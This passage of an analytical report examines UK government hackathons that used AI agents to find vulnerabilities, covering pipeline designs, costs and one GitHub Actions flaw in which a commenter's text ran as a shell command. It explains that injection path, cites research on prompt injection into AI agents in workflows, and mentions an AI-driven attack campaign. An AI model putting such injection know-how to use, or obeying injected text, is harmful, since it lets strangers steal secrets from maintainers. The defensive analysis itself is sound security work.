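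The ranking can already be misleading. Trivy's report probably includes a published severity score, so the outdated component may be listed first even if the service never uses the faulty part. The Semgrep result, which matters more here, may be forty lines further down.

In the discovery stage, the model follows the Semgrep lead into the page's file, reads the rest of it and finds that nothing checks who is logged in. This flaw is CWE-306 in the CWE list, missing authentication for a critical function. The model finds it partly by luck, because Semgrep had flagged the file for another reason. If the page had no search box, there would be no lead. The team's design would still let the model find the missing check by reading the source against the two lists, but only if it reached that file before the leads used up its token budget.

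In the chain-investigation stage, sub-agents look for ways to combine findings, which the scanners can't do. One sub-agent links the missing login check to the search box. Anyone who reaches the page can type a database command into the box and read tables unrelated to permits, such as the staff accounts. The two findings might each have been rated medium, but together they form a critical path. Another sub-agent tries to build a path from the old test password and stops because the test database no longer exists.

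Chains are also easy to get wrong because every link has to be correct. If a model is right about each link 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a chain of two links right 81% of the time and a chain of five only 59%. A long chain may still sound convincing. In the example, the sub-agent has missed the rule that limits administration pages to the council's network. The triage stage should catch this and reduce the path to one that starts inside the council. But if the rule is in a repository that the model can't access, the triage stage will confirm a critical finding that no outsider could exploit.

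Long attack chains can be real, though. In an exercise on its own research platform, AISI found a chain of five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the path as understandable but unintuitive, and unlikely to be found in routine review. AISI found it by letting models act inside a test version of the platform, where they could test whether each step worked. A model that has only read source code can't do this, so any chain it proposes is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

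### An audit turned into Claude Skills

A third design came from a department with hundreds of services. It distilled an organisation-wide audit into five "domain-specific" Claude Skills so that it could repeat the work on any repository. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre did not say what the five domains were, whether people or models had carried out the original audit, or whether the audit took place during the hackathons or earlier.

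A Skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that Claude loads for a particular kind of task, according to Anthropic's documentation. It must contain a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description. Anthropic made a Skill for PDF documents because Claude already understood them well but had limited ability to do things like fill in a form. A Skill gives Claude instructions to follow without retraining the model.

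Claude loads a Skill in stages, because a model can take account of only a limited amount of text at once. When it starts up, it reads only the names and descriptions. If a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. Anthropic says each Skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, and its instructions less than 5,000. (Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives lower figures, about 50 and 500.) Even at the higher figures, five Skills take up about 500 tokens at the start and at most 25,000 with all their instructions loaded, compared with about a million for reading a 100,000-line project once.

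Anthropic recommends that a Skill use written instructions for flexible guidance, scripts for reliability, and reference files for looking up facts. Claude can run a script without reading its contents into the conversation. A Skill for checking staff pages might include a script that lists every web address in a service, since the model could miss one by searching. The instructions might tell Claude to look for a login check on each address and, if it finds none, to look in the department's shared gateway before reporting that the check is missing. A reference file could list the login systems the department has approved.

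This Skill is invented, but it shows why a department might want one. The permit service's repository alone gives an agent no indication that a gateway exists. An auditor who has reviewed two hundred of the department's services knows about it, and can write it down once for every later search. The department wanted an approach that was consistent across repositories and across the people running the searches, and written instructions help with that. Without them, one person might ask Claude to "find security bugs" and another might give it a page of careful directions, and they would get very different results.

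Claude decides whether to load a Skill by comparing the task with the Skill's description, so it may not load a useful Skill if the description is vague. A Skill can also go out of date. If the department replaces its gateway and nobody edits the file, Claude may dismiss real weaknesses because of a safeguard that no longer exists. Claude applies the Skill consistently, so it will repeat the mistake in every repository.

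### Coverage, repeatability, cost and human time

GC3 did not publish results for each design, so a comparison has to rest mostly on how the designs work. AISI's exercise gives some outside evidence. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test version of their research platform, which contained no real data. One method was close to what the hackathon teams did, though without most of the structure. Staff pointed a commercial coding agent at the source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer.

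The six-agent pipeline probably has the widest coverage within a single repository, because its search isn't guided by scanner results or earlier audit findings, but it depends heavily on its triage stage. Starting with scanners makes it much less likely that a team will miss a leaked key or an outdated component, and the chain investigation can find combinations that an agent looking at one finding at a time would overlook. The Skills cover more services with the same effort. They are best at finding weaknesses like those in the original audit, and a new kind of weakness may get less attention because nobody wrote instructions for it.

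According to GC3's descriptions, all three designs worked from code, so they could miss weaknesses that appear only in a running system, such as a server whose settings differ from those in the repository. AISI found its five-step path with the two methods that let models act on the test system. One used an autonomous agent, and in the other a security researcher directed the model.

Only the scanners are fully predictable, so a team can rerun them to see whether a fix has removed a lead. The model stages that follow are less consistent, and so are the six agents, because a small difference in the triage results can change everything after them. A Skill keeps the instructions the same, and its scripts should give the same output each time, but Claude still has to interpret the results. A department that wants to know whether its code is getting safer from month to month should probably keep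 the scanners, whichever other design it uses.

Token costs depend on how often the models read the same code. If all six agents read a 100,000-line project in full, they would use about six million tokens before writing anything. In practice, the later agents probably open only the files they need. Scanners use no tokens, and a good ranking can keep the model from reading unimportant code, but each additional chain requires another sub-agent, which adds to the cost. The Skills let hundreds of services reuse the work of deciding what to look for. Careful scoping saves money in every design, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that badly scoped runs wasted tokens on low-value targets.

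Human time is likely to be a bigger constraint than tokens. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for its whole project. Reading source code with an agent took the least effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but it took more human time overall than the other methods. An experienced engineer found that many of the issues were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises the engineers had made deliberately, and others were already covered by a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked for. AISI used a second model to filter some reports, but its engineers still had to check the results.

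The hackathon designs address these problems to different degrees. A tracer or judge can look for safeguards elsewhere in the code, as the downgraded finding shows. But neither can easily recognise a deliberate compromise unless someone wrote down the reason, and a Skill is a good place to record it. The scanner-first design may need the most filtering, because it starts with false positives from four tools and then adds the model's own. However, a chain can save a reviewer time by showing which five of two hundred minor findings matter in combination.

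For a department with hundreds of similar services and few security staff, the Skills look like the best choice, provided that someone keeps them up to date. The six-agent pipeline makes more sense for a single important service, where it is worth having several agents debate each finding. A department could also combine approaches by sending the scanners' results to the triage agent and using a Skill to supply the tracer's instructions. Some teams may have done this, since GC3 built on the best approaches each week, but there is no mention of this in the case study. GC3 concluded that structure mattered more than the choice of model.

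### What GC3 kept to itself

GC3 did not publish the prompts, the code for the pipelines or the text of the five Skills. It published no results by team, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 407 findings came from the six-agent pipeline. The case study doesn't name the nine organisations or give the number of repositories, participants or working hours. It also omits the number of reports the reviewers rejected, which is the figure a department would most need to plan its staffing.

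In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced more work of this kind and linked to the case study, but gave no further detail about methods or models. By December, the government had still not published a breakdown of the findings by severity or department, according to Chapman's *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (2026).

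There may be good reasons for some of this. An attacker could use a Skill based on an audit of hundreds of services to learn which mistakes the department tends to make, and a table of results by department to choose where to look first. These reasons apply much less to a general pipeline in which one agent checks another's work. The tools were also new government code, so the open-by-default policy presumably covered them. Another public body can copy the outline of all three designs from the case study, but it will have to write and test its own prompts, and it won't be able to compare its results with those of the original teams.

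## What the 407 findings were and what they cost

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) published a single total of 407 findings for all nine organisations and described them in a few sentences. Some were critical weaknesses that left services open to authentication bypass, data exposure or remote code execution. Departments already understood some of the findings and had compensating controls in place, while others were unknown to them. Departments had remediated all the critical weaknesses by the time GC3 published, and nobody had found evidence that an attacker had exploited any of the 407.

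### The critical weaknesses

Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, and an authentication bypass is a way around that check. Suppose residents who forget their password for the parking-permit service get a six-digit code by text message and type it into a web page, which compares it with the code on record. If a resident has never asked for a code, the record is blank. A stranger can then enter that resident's email address, leave the code box empty and get a match, which lets them set a new password and take over the account.

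Data exposure can happen without anyone getting past a login. Suppose the council publishes a map showing how many permits each street has. To draw the map, a visitor's browser downloads a file in which a developer has left every permit holder's name and address. The map shows only the totals, but anyone can open the file with the browser's built-in tools.

Remote code execution is usually worse than either, because an outsider who can run commands on a computer may be able to read its data and create accounts too. The only flaw GC3 described in detail allowed remote code execution through an automated workflow on GitHub.

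GC3 did not say how many of the findings were critical. It said only that departments used their "existing frameworks" to rate them, so two of the nine organisations may have rated the same flaw differently. Many security teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method that scores a weakness from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9 or more as critical. They then adjust the rating for what the service does. The blank-code flaw, for example, would matter far more on a benefits service than on one for booking meeting rooms.

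### What was fixed, what was known and what was exploited

GC3 claimed complete remediation only for the critical weaknesses. It also said that departments patched critical and high-risk issues "assessed as exploitable". A high-risk weakness that a department judged impossible to exploit may therefore still be in the code, and GC3 did not say what happened to the medium- and low-risk ones. Leaving some of them unpatched is normal and often sensible. Witts reported that the NCSC's Paul Chichester said in his conference remarks in June, "We can't patch everything".

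The sentence about known and unknown findings combines whether the department knew about a weakness with whether anything guarded against it. A department may know that a component is out of date but have no safeguard, because the money to replace it arrives next year. Another weakness may be new to the department but harmless because a gateway happens to block attacks on it. GC3 didn't say how many findings fell into either group. Reporting a known weakness isn't a discovery, but it can still be useful, for instance as a check that the agent works.

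The statement about exploitation is broader, since it covers every finding, but it depends on what records the departments had. In the permit service's log, a stranger's blank-code reset might look like any other password reset. If the council deletes its logs after 90 days, they no longer show an attack from last year. Given the poor monitoring the National Audit Office had described, a lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be from an organisation with good logs. GC3 did not describe what the departments checked.

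It is also unclear whether GC3 counted the findings before or after people reviewed them. The total looks too small to be raw output. GC3 says agents produce candidates "far faster than humans can validate them", and Anthropic's scan of just over 1,000 open-source projects produced about 23 findings per project. If the nine organisations had counted everything their agents reported over a month, the total would probably have been in the thousands. Some filtering therefore seems likely, at least by the later stages of the pipelines, but a person may not have confirmed all 407.

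### How the claim grew

Muncaster began an article on 15 June by saying that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". This may be true, but "hundreds" means at least 200 fixes, and GC3 gave no number. The article later makes the narrower claim that departments had remediated all critical and high-risk weaknesses assessed as exploitable, which merges two of GC3's sentences. GC3 said that departments had remediated all critical weaknesses, but the article's wording leaves open whether some remained because nobody could exploit them. The article also makes a firmer claim about high-risk weaknesses, which GC3 did not say departments had finished patching.

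Muncaster also called the previously unknown findings "zero days", a term for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. The term is defensible, but people mostly use it for secret flaws in products such as browsers and phones, where an attacker can use them against millions of people. An unnoticed error in one department's web page usually puts only that service and its users at risk.

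Two smaller mistakes could mislead anyone who cites the article. Muncaster dated the case study 21 June, six days after the article appeared, but the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) published it on 12 June. The article also refers to nine "departments", while GC3 wrote "organisations", a term that can include agencies and other public bodies. Readers who compare nine departments with the 18 the government reported in December may conclude that the programme exactly doubled, which the published figures can't establish.

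The testing company Intertek (2026) wrote on its blog that without human experts the model "produced false alarms and low confidence findings that overwhelmed security teams". GC3 did not report that any team in the hackathons was overwhelmed. It had warned that weak review leaves stretched teams to deal with such findings, but it reported that careful scoping and filtering had kept human review focused.

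The government later overstated the result too. In October the Cabinet Office announced that two pilots had helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities", and linked those words to the June case study. The higher number includes the second phase, but the case study doesn't support "fix" even for the first phase. In the summary at the top of the press release, the Cabinet Office dropped the word "potential" and wrote that the pilots had "identified and addressed" the vulnerabilities.

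### What £13,000 paid for

The £13,000 was the amount spent on tokens, not the number of tokens used. At roughly ten tokens a line, 13,000 tokens would cover only about 1,300 lines of code, less than many small services contain. Muncaster converted the bill to $17,467. Even at the $25 per million input tokens that Anthropic later charged for Mythos Preview, that would buy about 700 million input tokens, enough for a model to read 700 projects of 100,000 lines each once. How much the models actually read is unknown because GC3 did not publish the prices it paid.

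The bill works out at about £32 per finding, or about £1,440 per organisation for an average of 45 findings. Organisations may have differed widely from this average, since one department had hundreds of services and another organisation may have had only a few.

These figures exclude staff time, which GC3 did not publish, so any fuller estimate needs an assumption. If 30 people, about three from each organisation and a few specialists, each spent four days on the hackathons, they would have worked 120 person-days. At £500 a day for salary, pension and overheads, their time would cost £60,000, raising the total to £73,000 and the cost per finding to about £179. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed staff time.

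| Assumed staff time | Total cost | Cost per finding | Tokens as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £13,000 | £32 | 100% |
| 60 person-days | £43,000 | £106 | 30% |
| 120 person-days | £73,000 | £179 | 18% |
| 240 person-days | £133,000 | £327 | 10% |

The higher rows may well be more accurate, since people had to build the tools and check the results, and some of this work probably continued between the weekly meetings. None of the rows includes repairs. If 100 of the findings each took two days to fix, test and release, the repairs would cost £100,000 at the same rate, which is more than the whole search cost in the 120-day case.

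A second search could cost more or less per finding than the first. The teams spent part of the month writing prompts and pipelines they can reuse, which lowers the cost. But they have presumably found the easier flaws in the code they searched, so another run over the same repositories may cost as much and find less.

### Comparison with a conventional security test

Organisations usually buy this kind of scrutiny as a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission and report how far they got. GC3 did not compare its costs with the price of one. As a rough guide, suppose a testing company charges £1,000 per tester per day. The £13,000 token bill would then buy 13 days of testing across all nine organisations, or less than a day and a half each. With the assumed staff time included, £73,000 would buy 73 days, or about eight per organisation, which might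 be enough to test one service in each. On these assumptions, the hackathons look very cheap when only the tokens are counted, but adding staff time makes the cost look more like an ordinary security budget.

A penetration test would also give the department something different for its money. A tester works mainly on the running service, so they can catch mistakes in its live settings that a search of source code would miss, and they normally demonstrate that an attack works before reporting it. The hackathon teams worked from source code, so they could cover many repositories in the time a tester spends on one service and check pages that a tester might never come across. Although the AI search found flaws at £32 each, it doesn't replace penetration testing.

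### Work that once took weeks or months

Chichester's remark about "weeks or months" was the government's boldest claim about speed. He made it at Infosecurity Europe, a trade conference in London, just after saying that AI was "democratizing pentesting and red teaming". (Red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate a particular kind of attacker, often to see whether the defenders notice.) In the remarks Witts reported, he gave no example or measurement and did not name the hackathons. He may have had other government work in mind as well.

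GC3 published no timings to support the claim either, but it is fairly plausible. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, a 100,000-line project takes 333 hours, or nine working weeks, and a model can read the same code far faster. Human experts rarely work like that, though. They run scanners, go straight to the login and payment code, and skip most of the rest, so they might find an obvious missing check on the first morning. The claim is more convincing for flaws that span several services, because a person would have to learn how each service works before noticing the gap between them. GC3 reported that the models traced such flaws, but didn't say how many they traced or how long that took.

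To test the claim properly, GC3 could have given some of the same repositories to experienced reviewers without AI and recorded when they found each flaw. It would also have had to count the time people spent checking the models' output, because an agent might report a real flaw in ten minutes along with 30 false ones that take a specialist two days to dismiss.

The hackathons provide less support for the word "democratizing". AISI and NCSC specialists worked closely with the teams, and GC3 concluded that the best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. This is evidence that experts with AI can cover a lot of code, but not that a department without such experts could get the same results.

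### The missing figures

Whether the 407 findings were worth the money depends mainly on how many were real, new and serious. GC3 did not publish these proportions. The next table shows how much they matter by comparing two invented breakdowns, both consistent with GC3's published statements and based on the assumed total cost of £73,000.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 407 | 407 |
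| False positives | 41 (10%) | 163 (40%) |
| Real weaknesses | 366 | 244 |
| Real but already known | 92 (25%) | 146 (60%) |
| Real and new | 274 | 98 |
| Real, new, and high or critical | 82 (30%) | 10 (10%) |
| Cost of each in the row above | £890 | £7,300 |

Even £7,300 might be good value for finding a flaw that would have let a stranger into a service used by millions. But a department deciding whether to copy the exercise would plan very differently for the two cases, because its staff would examine about 40 reports for every serious new weakness in the unfavourable case and about five in the favourable one.

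The number of repositories searched in the first phase would show how thorough the search was. It would also help in interpreting the total, because 407 findings in 50 repositories would suggest much worse code, or much looser counting, than 407 in 500. Chapman reported 548 repositories and 1,352 findings, but for both phases together. If the first phase had the same average of about 2.5 findings per repository, the teams searched about 165 repositories. This is only a guess, because the second phase was due to include closed-source code and more models.

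The other missing figure is how many of the 407 findings the scanners would have found alone. If they would have found 300, the models added 107, at a token cost of about £121 each. At least one team could have made this comparison fairly easily, because it had run four scanners before its model. It only needed to mark which of its final findings the scanners had already reported.

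## The one flaw described in detail: an automated workflow that ran a stranger's text

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) described one flaw in detail. It was in a repository that supported "a key government digital service", in the GitHub Actions (automated jobs that test and release code) rather than the code of the service itself. A stranger could post a comment on GitHub and have part of it run as a command.

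### Jobs, runners and pull requests

GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically when an event occurs in a repository. Suppose the developers of the council's parking-permit service want to test every change to the code. They write a file called a workflow, which names an event and lists the steps to run. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps. An organisation can also use its own machines as runners.

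A job that only tests code needs little access, but one that releases a new version needs a key to the council's servers. Developers store such keys with GitHub as "secrets" for the runner to use. GitHub also gives each job a temporary access token for the repository. The job can use this token to read the code, change it or reply to comments, depending on the token's permissions.

Anyone can propose a change to a public repository by opening a pull request. A stranger copies the repository to their own account, edits the copy and asks the council's developers to accept the edit. The developers want test results before they decide, but testing the change means running the stranger's code. The stranger can also rewrite the workflow file in the copy, and GitHub will run the rewritten version.

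GitHub therefore limits what these jobs can do. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a job started by an outsider's pull request gets a read-only token and no other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the job before it runs, a rule that GitHub (2021) introduced for first-time contributors. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to read the proposed changes first, especially any to workflow files. The approval rule mainly exists to stop strangers using GitHub's computers for their own purposes. If a maintainer approves a malicious change by mistake, the limits on the token and secrets still protect the repository.

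### From a comment to a command

The government workflow started when someone commented on an open pull request. Teams set up such workflows so that a developer can, for example, have GitHub put a proposed change on a test site by typing a short instruction under it. GitHub treats the comment as a separate event from the pull request itself. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists this event as "issue_comment", which covers comments on both pull requests and issues (bug reports and other discussions).

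GitHub warns that the approval rule for pull requests doesn't apply to this event. The job can also have secrets and a token with write access. This is somewhat reasonable because GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, so a stranger can't rewrite the steps, although the stranger still writes the comment.

In the case GC3 described, an outsider could start a chain of workflows by posting a "specially structured comment". The workflow passed text from the comment into the deployment parameters, the settings that control where and how a job releases code. When a later step substituted those settings into the job's environment, it executed whatever commands the outsider had written.

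GC3 did not publish the workflow, so the exact mechanism isn't known, but an invented example shows how this kind of flaw can work. The permit team's workflow contains a command for releasing code to a test site, with a blank for the site's name. A developer supplies the name in a comment. A step copies the comment into the blank without checking that it is only a name, then passes the finished line to the runner's command interpreter. The interpreter doesn't distinguish the team's text from the commenter's, so if the comment contains a second command in the right format, the interpreter runs that too.

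GitHub's *Script injections* explains the class of flaw the government found, in which text from outside "might be interpreted as code". Lobacevski (2021) described it in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, on the website of GitHub's security lab, more than five years before the hackathons.

### What an attacker could have reached

Control of a runner is less alarming than it sounds, because running people's code is its purpose. GitHub describes tools of this kind as offering "remote code execution as a service". The remote code execution that GC3 reported was on the runner, not on the servers that hold the public's data. GC3 didn't say whether the runner was one of GitHub's or an organisation's own machine. GitHub's runners are temporary, so an attacker couldn't have stayed on one. An organisation's own machine might not be temporary, which is why GitHub advises against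 using one for public repositories.

GC3 said an attacker could potentially have extracted the secrets and tokens available to the workflow, including the repository's access token. The attacker might then have used these to manipulate pull requests, approve workflow activity, change who counted as a trusted contributor and reach further secrets.

For the permit service, an attacker might propose a change to the login page that sends every password to another website. They could use the stolen token to get the change accepted, and the council's release job would then put it on the live site. This would work only if the token allowed code changes and no other rule required a colleague's review. A workflow that releases code probably also has a key to the servers, and stealing that key might give the attacker a shorter route.

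GC3 did not publish the token's permissions or the list of secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much access an attacker would have gained. It presented the flaw as an example of a critical vulnerability, so the department must have fixed it by 12 June, along with the other critical ones.

### Would a scanner have found it?

Each step of this workflow could look harmless by itself. Starting a job from a comment is a normal feature, and the job has to read the comment to know what to do. Jobs also often pass settings to one another. The step that executes the text may not mention a comment, because by then the text is labelled as a deployment setting. A scanner with a rule against putting comments directly into commands would miss the flaw.

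A person or an AI agent can catch the flaw by following the comment's text from step to step until they reach the one that executes it. Some scanners can do this too, using a method called taint tracking. The scanner marks outside text as "tainted" and follows it until the text either goes no further or reaches a dangerous operation.

GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, once had a single rule for workflows, which caught only simple cases. GitHub then added taint tracking and 18 new rules, and its researchers reported more than 90 vulnerabilities in over 75 open-source workflows. One of these, in a repository for Microsoft's Azure command-line tool, was quite similar to the government's flaw. The title of a pull request passed through several commands and into the settings for later steps, where an attacker could have used it to steal secrets.

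CodeQL now has a rule for almost exactly this problem. GitHub's *Environment variable built from user-controlled sources* gives the rule a severity of 9 and rates its precision very high. GitHub (2025) made workflow scanning generally available in April 2025, a year before the hackathons. The scanning is free for public repositories, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

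GC3's claim that traditional scanners can't trace vulnerabilities across service boundaries therefore shouldn't be applied to this flaw. GC3 didn't apply it here, but a reader of the case study easily could. CodeQL might still have missed the flaw, because it relies on lists of where outside text enters and which operations are dangerous, and an old workflow might use something that isn't on them. It also had only basic support for Bash, the language of many workflow scripts, when GitHub introduced the new rules.

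GC3 didn't say which team found the flaw, or how. The first lead may have come from a scanner, since the team that began with scanners used Semgrep, which has a rule for outside text in one kind of workflow script.

Scanners vary a great deal on this class of weakness. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners, five of which had rules for injection. On the same 2,722 workflows, those five reported between 5 and 1,778 injection weaknesses. The researchers also checked 54 workflows by hand and found 14 such weaknesses. Semgrep detected 57% of them, and 73% of its reports were correct, which works out to eight found, six missed and three false positives. The sample is small, and the study excluded CodeQL because part of that tool isn't open source.

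Checking a scanner's results helps separate real flaws from false positives. The security company Plerion (2026) searched for a dangerous workflow pattern and got 90 matches. After tracing them, it confirmed 48 as exploitable, dismissed 28 as false positives and judged 5 adequately guarded, with 9 still to check. An AI agent could do much of that tracing, as in the scanner-first design from the hackathons.

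The main obstacle may have been getting flaws fixed rather than finding them. During CodeQL's trial period, GitHub detected more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in the workflows of 158,000 repositories, and maintainers fixed about 15%. Many were probably minor, since one of the most common was a missing permissions statement. Even if someone had switched on the scanner for the government workflow, its warning could have gone unread in a list like that.

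### GitHub's standard defences

The most direct way to stop the workflow from running a stranger's text is to treat that text as data. GitHub recommends storing it in a variable and having the script read the variable inside quotation marks, so that the interpreter handles the text as a value and doesn't run it. Every later step has to handle the text just as safely, because the government workflow passed it through the deployment settings before anything executed it. The permit team could also accept only names on a list of its test sites.

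The team could also have the workflow check that the commenter is a colleague before it does anything else. That would have stopped outsiders from using the government workflow. GitHub warns that this check isn't enough if the job also runs code from the pull request, because an attacker can wait for a developer to comment and then quickly replace the code. In June GitHub (2026) began a public preview of central rules on who can start jobs and which events can trigger them. A large department could use these rules to protect hundreds of repositories without first correcting every workflow file.

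Another defence is to give the job as little access as possible. GitHub recommends a token that can only read the code by default, with more permissions only for the jobs that need them. Developers can handle outsiders' requests in a separate job that has no secrets, and require a named person's approval before any job receives the keys for a release. An attacker might still manage to run a command, but would find little worth stealing.

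GC3 called the workflow "legacy", so perhaps the department could have deleted it. An unused workflow will still start when someone posts the right comment, until a developer removes or disables it. GitHub also advises teams to review their secrets periodically and remove those they no longer need.

GitHub has tightened its defaults since the hackathons, but mostly against a related flaw, in which a privileged job downloads and runs an outsider's code. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code to block the most common forms of this, though the change doesn't cover jobs that start from comments. GitHub also plans to block one risky pull-request event by default in public repositories from 2 December, but neither measure would have stopped the government's flaw.

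Treating text as data becomes harder when the workflow contains an AI agent, which reads the developer's instructions and the stranger's comment together and may follow either. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed 496 exploitable cases. Only 21 of the 1,033 ready-made components it also examined for such workflows had explicit controls on who could use them. Limits on who can start the job and what it can reach still help, but quotation marks don't solve this problem.

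### The attack on Nx

In August 2025 attackers used this kind of flaw against Nx, a popular tool for building and testing software. They used their access to publish altered versions of Nx, which collected keys and passwords from the computers of people who installed them. The security company JFrog traced the attack to a workflow that allowed code injection, and put the number of leaked secrets at 83,000.

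Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) emphasises the event that started the Nx job, a kind of pull request trigger that gives a job the repository's own privileges. A comment started the government job, but it too could run an outsider's text with access to the repository's secrets. The Nx attack was large because many developers installed the tool. Few people outside government are likely to install a government service's code, so a similar attack there would more likely have harmed the service and its users.

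Attackers had also begun to automate the search for such workflows by the time of the hackathons. In early 2026 an AI-powered campaign called hackerbot-claw exploited untrusted input in GitHub Actions and ran code in more than half the repositories it targeted, according to Datadog Security Labs. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* counted seven successful attacks in that campaign and described another attacker who opened over 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours that spring.

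## The lessons the government drew, tested against other evidence

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) concluded from the hackathons that the structure of a search matters most, the choice of model matters less, triage is essential, and finding a weakness isn't the same as fixing it. GC3 published little data to support these lessons, but AISI and several companies ran similar searches in 2026 and published more. Their results mostly support what GC3 said about triage and fixing. The evidence for its claim about models is weaker. The claim seems right for routine scanning, but a better model can make a large difference to finding difficult flaws, and probably a larger one to carrying out an attack.

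### Structure

According to GC3, the strongest results came from using models as "tightly scoped components inside a structured pipeline". Each model had a narrow job, such as checking one reported weakness, and the ordinary software around it, called a harness, passed its answer to the next stage. GC3 said task-specific harnesses let the teams search more code while controlling false positives and hallucination (a model stating invented things as fact).

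All three designs GC3 described had a good deal of structure, so they can't show what structure added. To measure that, a team would have had to ask the same model to find flaws in the same code without a pipeline and compare the results. Some teams may have started without a pipeline in the first week, but GC3 reported no such comparison.

AISI's search of its own research platform comes closer to one. Of the three methods, the one with the least preparation, a coding agent reading the source code, was the noisiest. AISI concluded that the methods with more human preparation gave "more conclusive and actionable results". But those methods also let the model act on a running system, so the results may have improved because the model could test its guesses, not because people had structured its work.

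APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, makes a bolder case for the harness. A researcher built a search workflow on the open-source framework IronCurtain and used commercially available models to reproduce findings of the kind Anthropic had announced for Mythos Preview.

Semgrep got a much less encouraging result in April. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes how the company gave a whole file to five models other than Mythos, three flagship and two open-source, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None identified the flaw that Mythos had found. Across two such flaws, the models succeeded only with "extremely revealing hints". Semgrep sells code-scanning products, so it has some interest in showing that models struggle by themselves. Its explanation is still plausible: checking a flaw someone has already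 described is far easier than discovering it. The APNIC researcher may have had this advantage, since Anthropic had already described several of its flaws in public.

The same issue came up in a dispute over AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which many people cited as evidence that cheap models could do what Mythos did. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that AISLE, another security company, gave its models a much easier task than Anthropic gave Mythos. AISLE's models judged code that researchers had already picked out, whereas Mythos had to search for the flaw. AISLE therefore did not show that a cheap model could find the same vulnerabilities in a large codebase.

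A good harness can make up for some of a model's lack of skill by turning the harder task into the easier one, but it creates more triage work. Suppose a project has 5,000 functions (blocks of code that each do one job), and three of them have a serious flaw. A model told to search the whole project has to decide where to look. A harness can instead go through the functions one at a time and prompt the model with a narrow question about each. If the model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless functions, the team gets about 100 false alarms and at most three real flaws. The harness may also miss a flaw that depends on several functions together.

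### The choice of model

GC3 wrote that "many near-frontier and frontier models perform comparably at scanning code" if the architecture and task design are right. It attributed this to AISI's research and said the hackathons had borne it out. GC3 didn't name the research, and no post listed on AISI's blog from before 12 June has a title about scanning code. The research may be unpublished, in which case outsiders can't check its design or numbers.

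The nearest published evidence is AISI's July account of the exercise on its own platform. Every model that AISI used found something worth patching, and AISI advised that a search with any recent language model would probably be valuable. But it gave no scores for individual models and reported that their strengths differed. The most capable models combined several flaws into an attack. A single model with strong cyber skills found the five-step path to other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's account suggests that a department can get useful results from an ordinary model, but not that every model would produce the same results.

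Even quite old models can find unknown flaws. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that university researchers had found 15 such flaws in open-source projects in spring 2025. They used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), which were about a year old by the time of the hackathons.

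*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran a fairer comparison in November. Echo gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the same harness, the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, and the same validation process. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and issues that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, while 20 were found by two models and 100 by a single model.

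These figures imply that each model found about 48 of the 121 on average. Models can therefore find similar numbers of flaws, but almost entirely different ones. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since a model's results vary from run to run. Either way, a department that runs one model once will miss many flaws.

The overlap between the models' findings gives a rough estimate of how many issues they missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark some fish, release them, and check how many in a second catch have marks. The fewer marked fish they catch, the larger the population is likely to be. In Echo's test, any two models shared about eight issues on average, or a sixth of the 48 that each had found. If each model found about a sixth of all the issues, the projects contained nearly 300, and the three models together missed more than half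 of them. This assumes that all 121 issues are real and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither is likely, so the estimate is only a guide. But it suggests that GC3 was right to plan a second phase with additional models, and that the code searched in the hackathons probably contained more weaknesses than the teams reported.

The choice also affects where a department can run its search. Models with downloadable weights can run on the government's own computers, which would help with closed-source code that a department doesn't want to send to a company. In July, AISI estimated that such models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a slightly wider range than Kimmich and John gave. If GC3 is right that near-frontier models are good enough for scanning, that lag shouldn't matter much.

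### AISI's hardest cyber range

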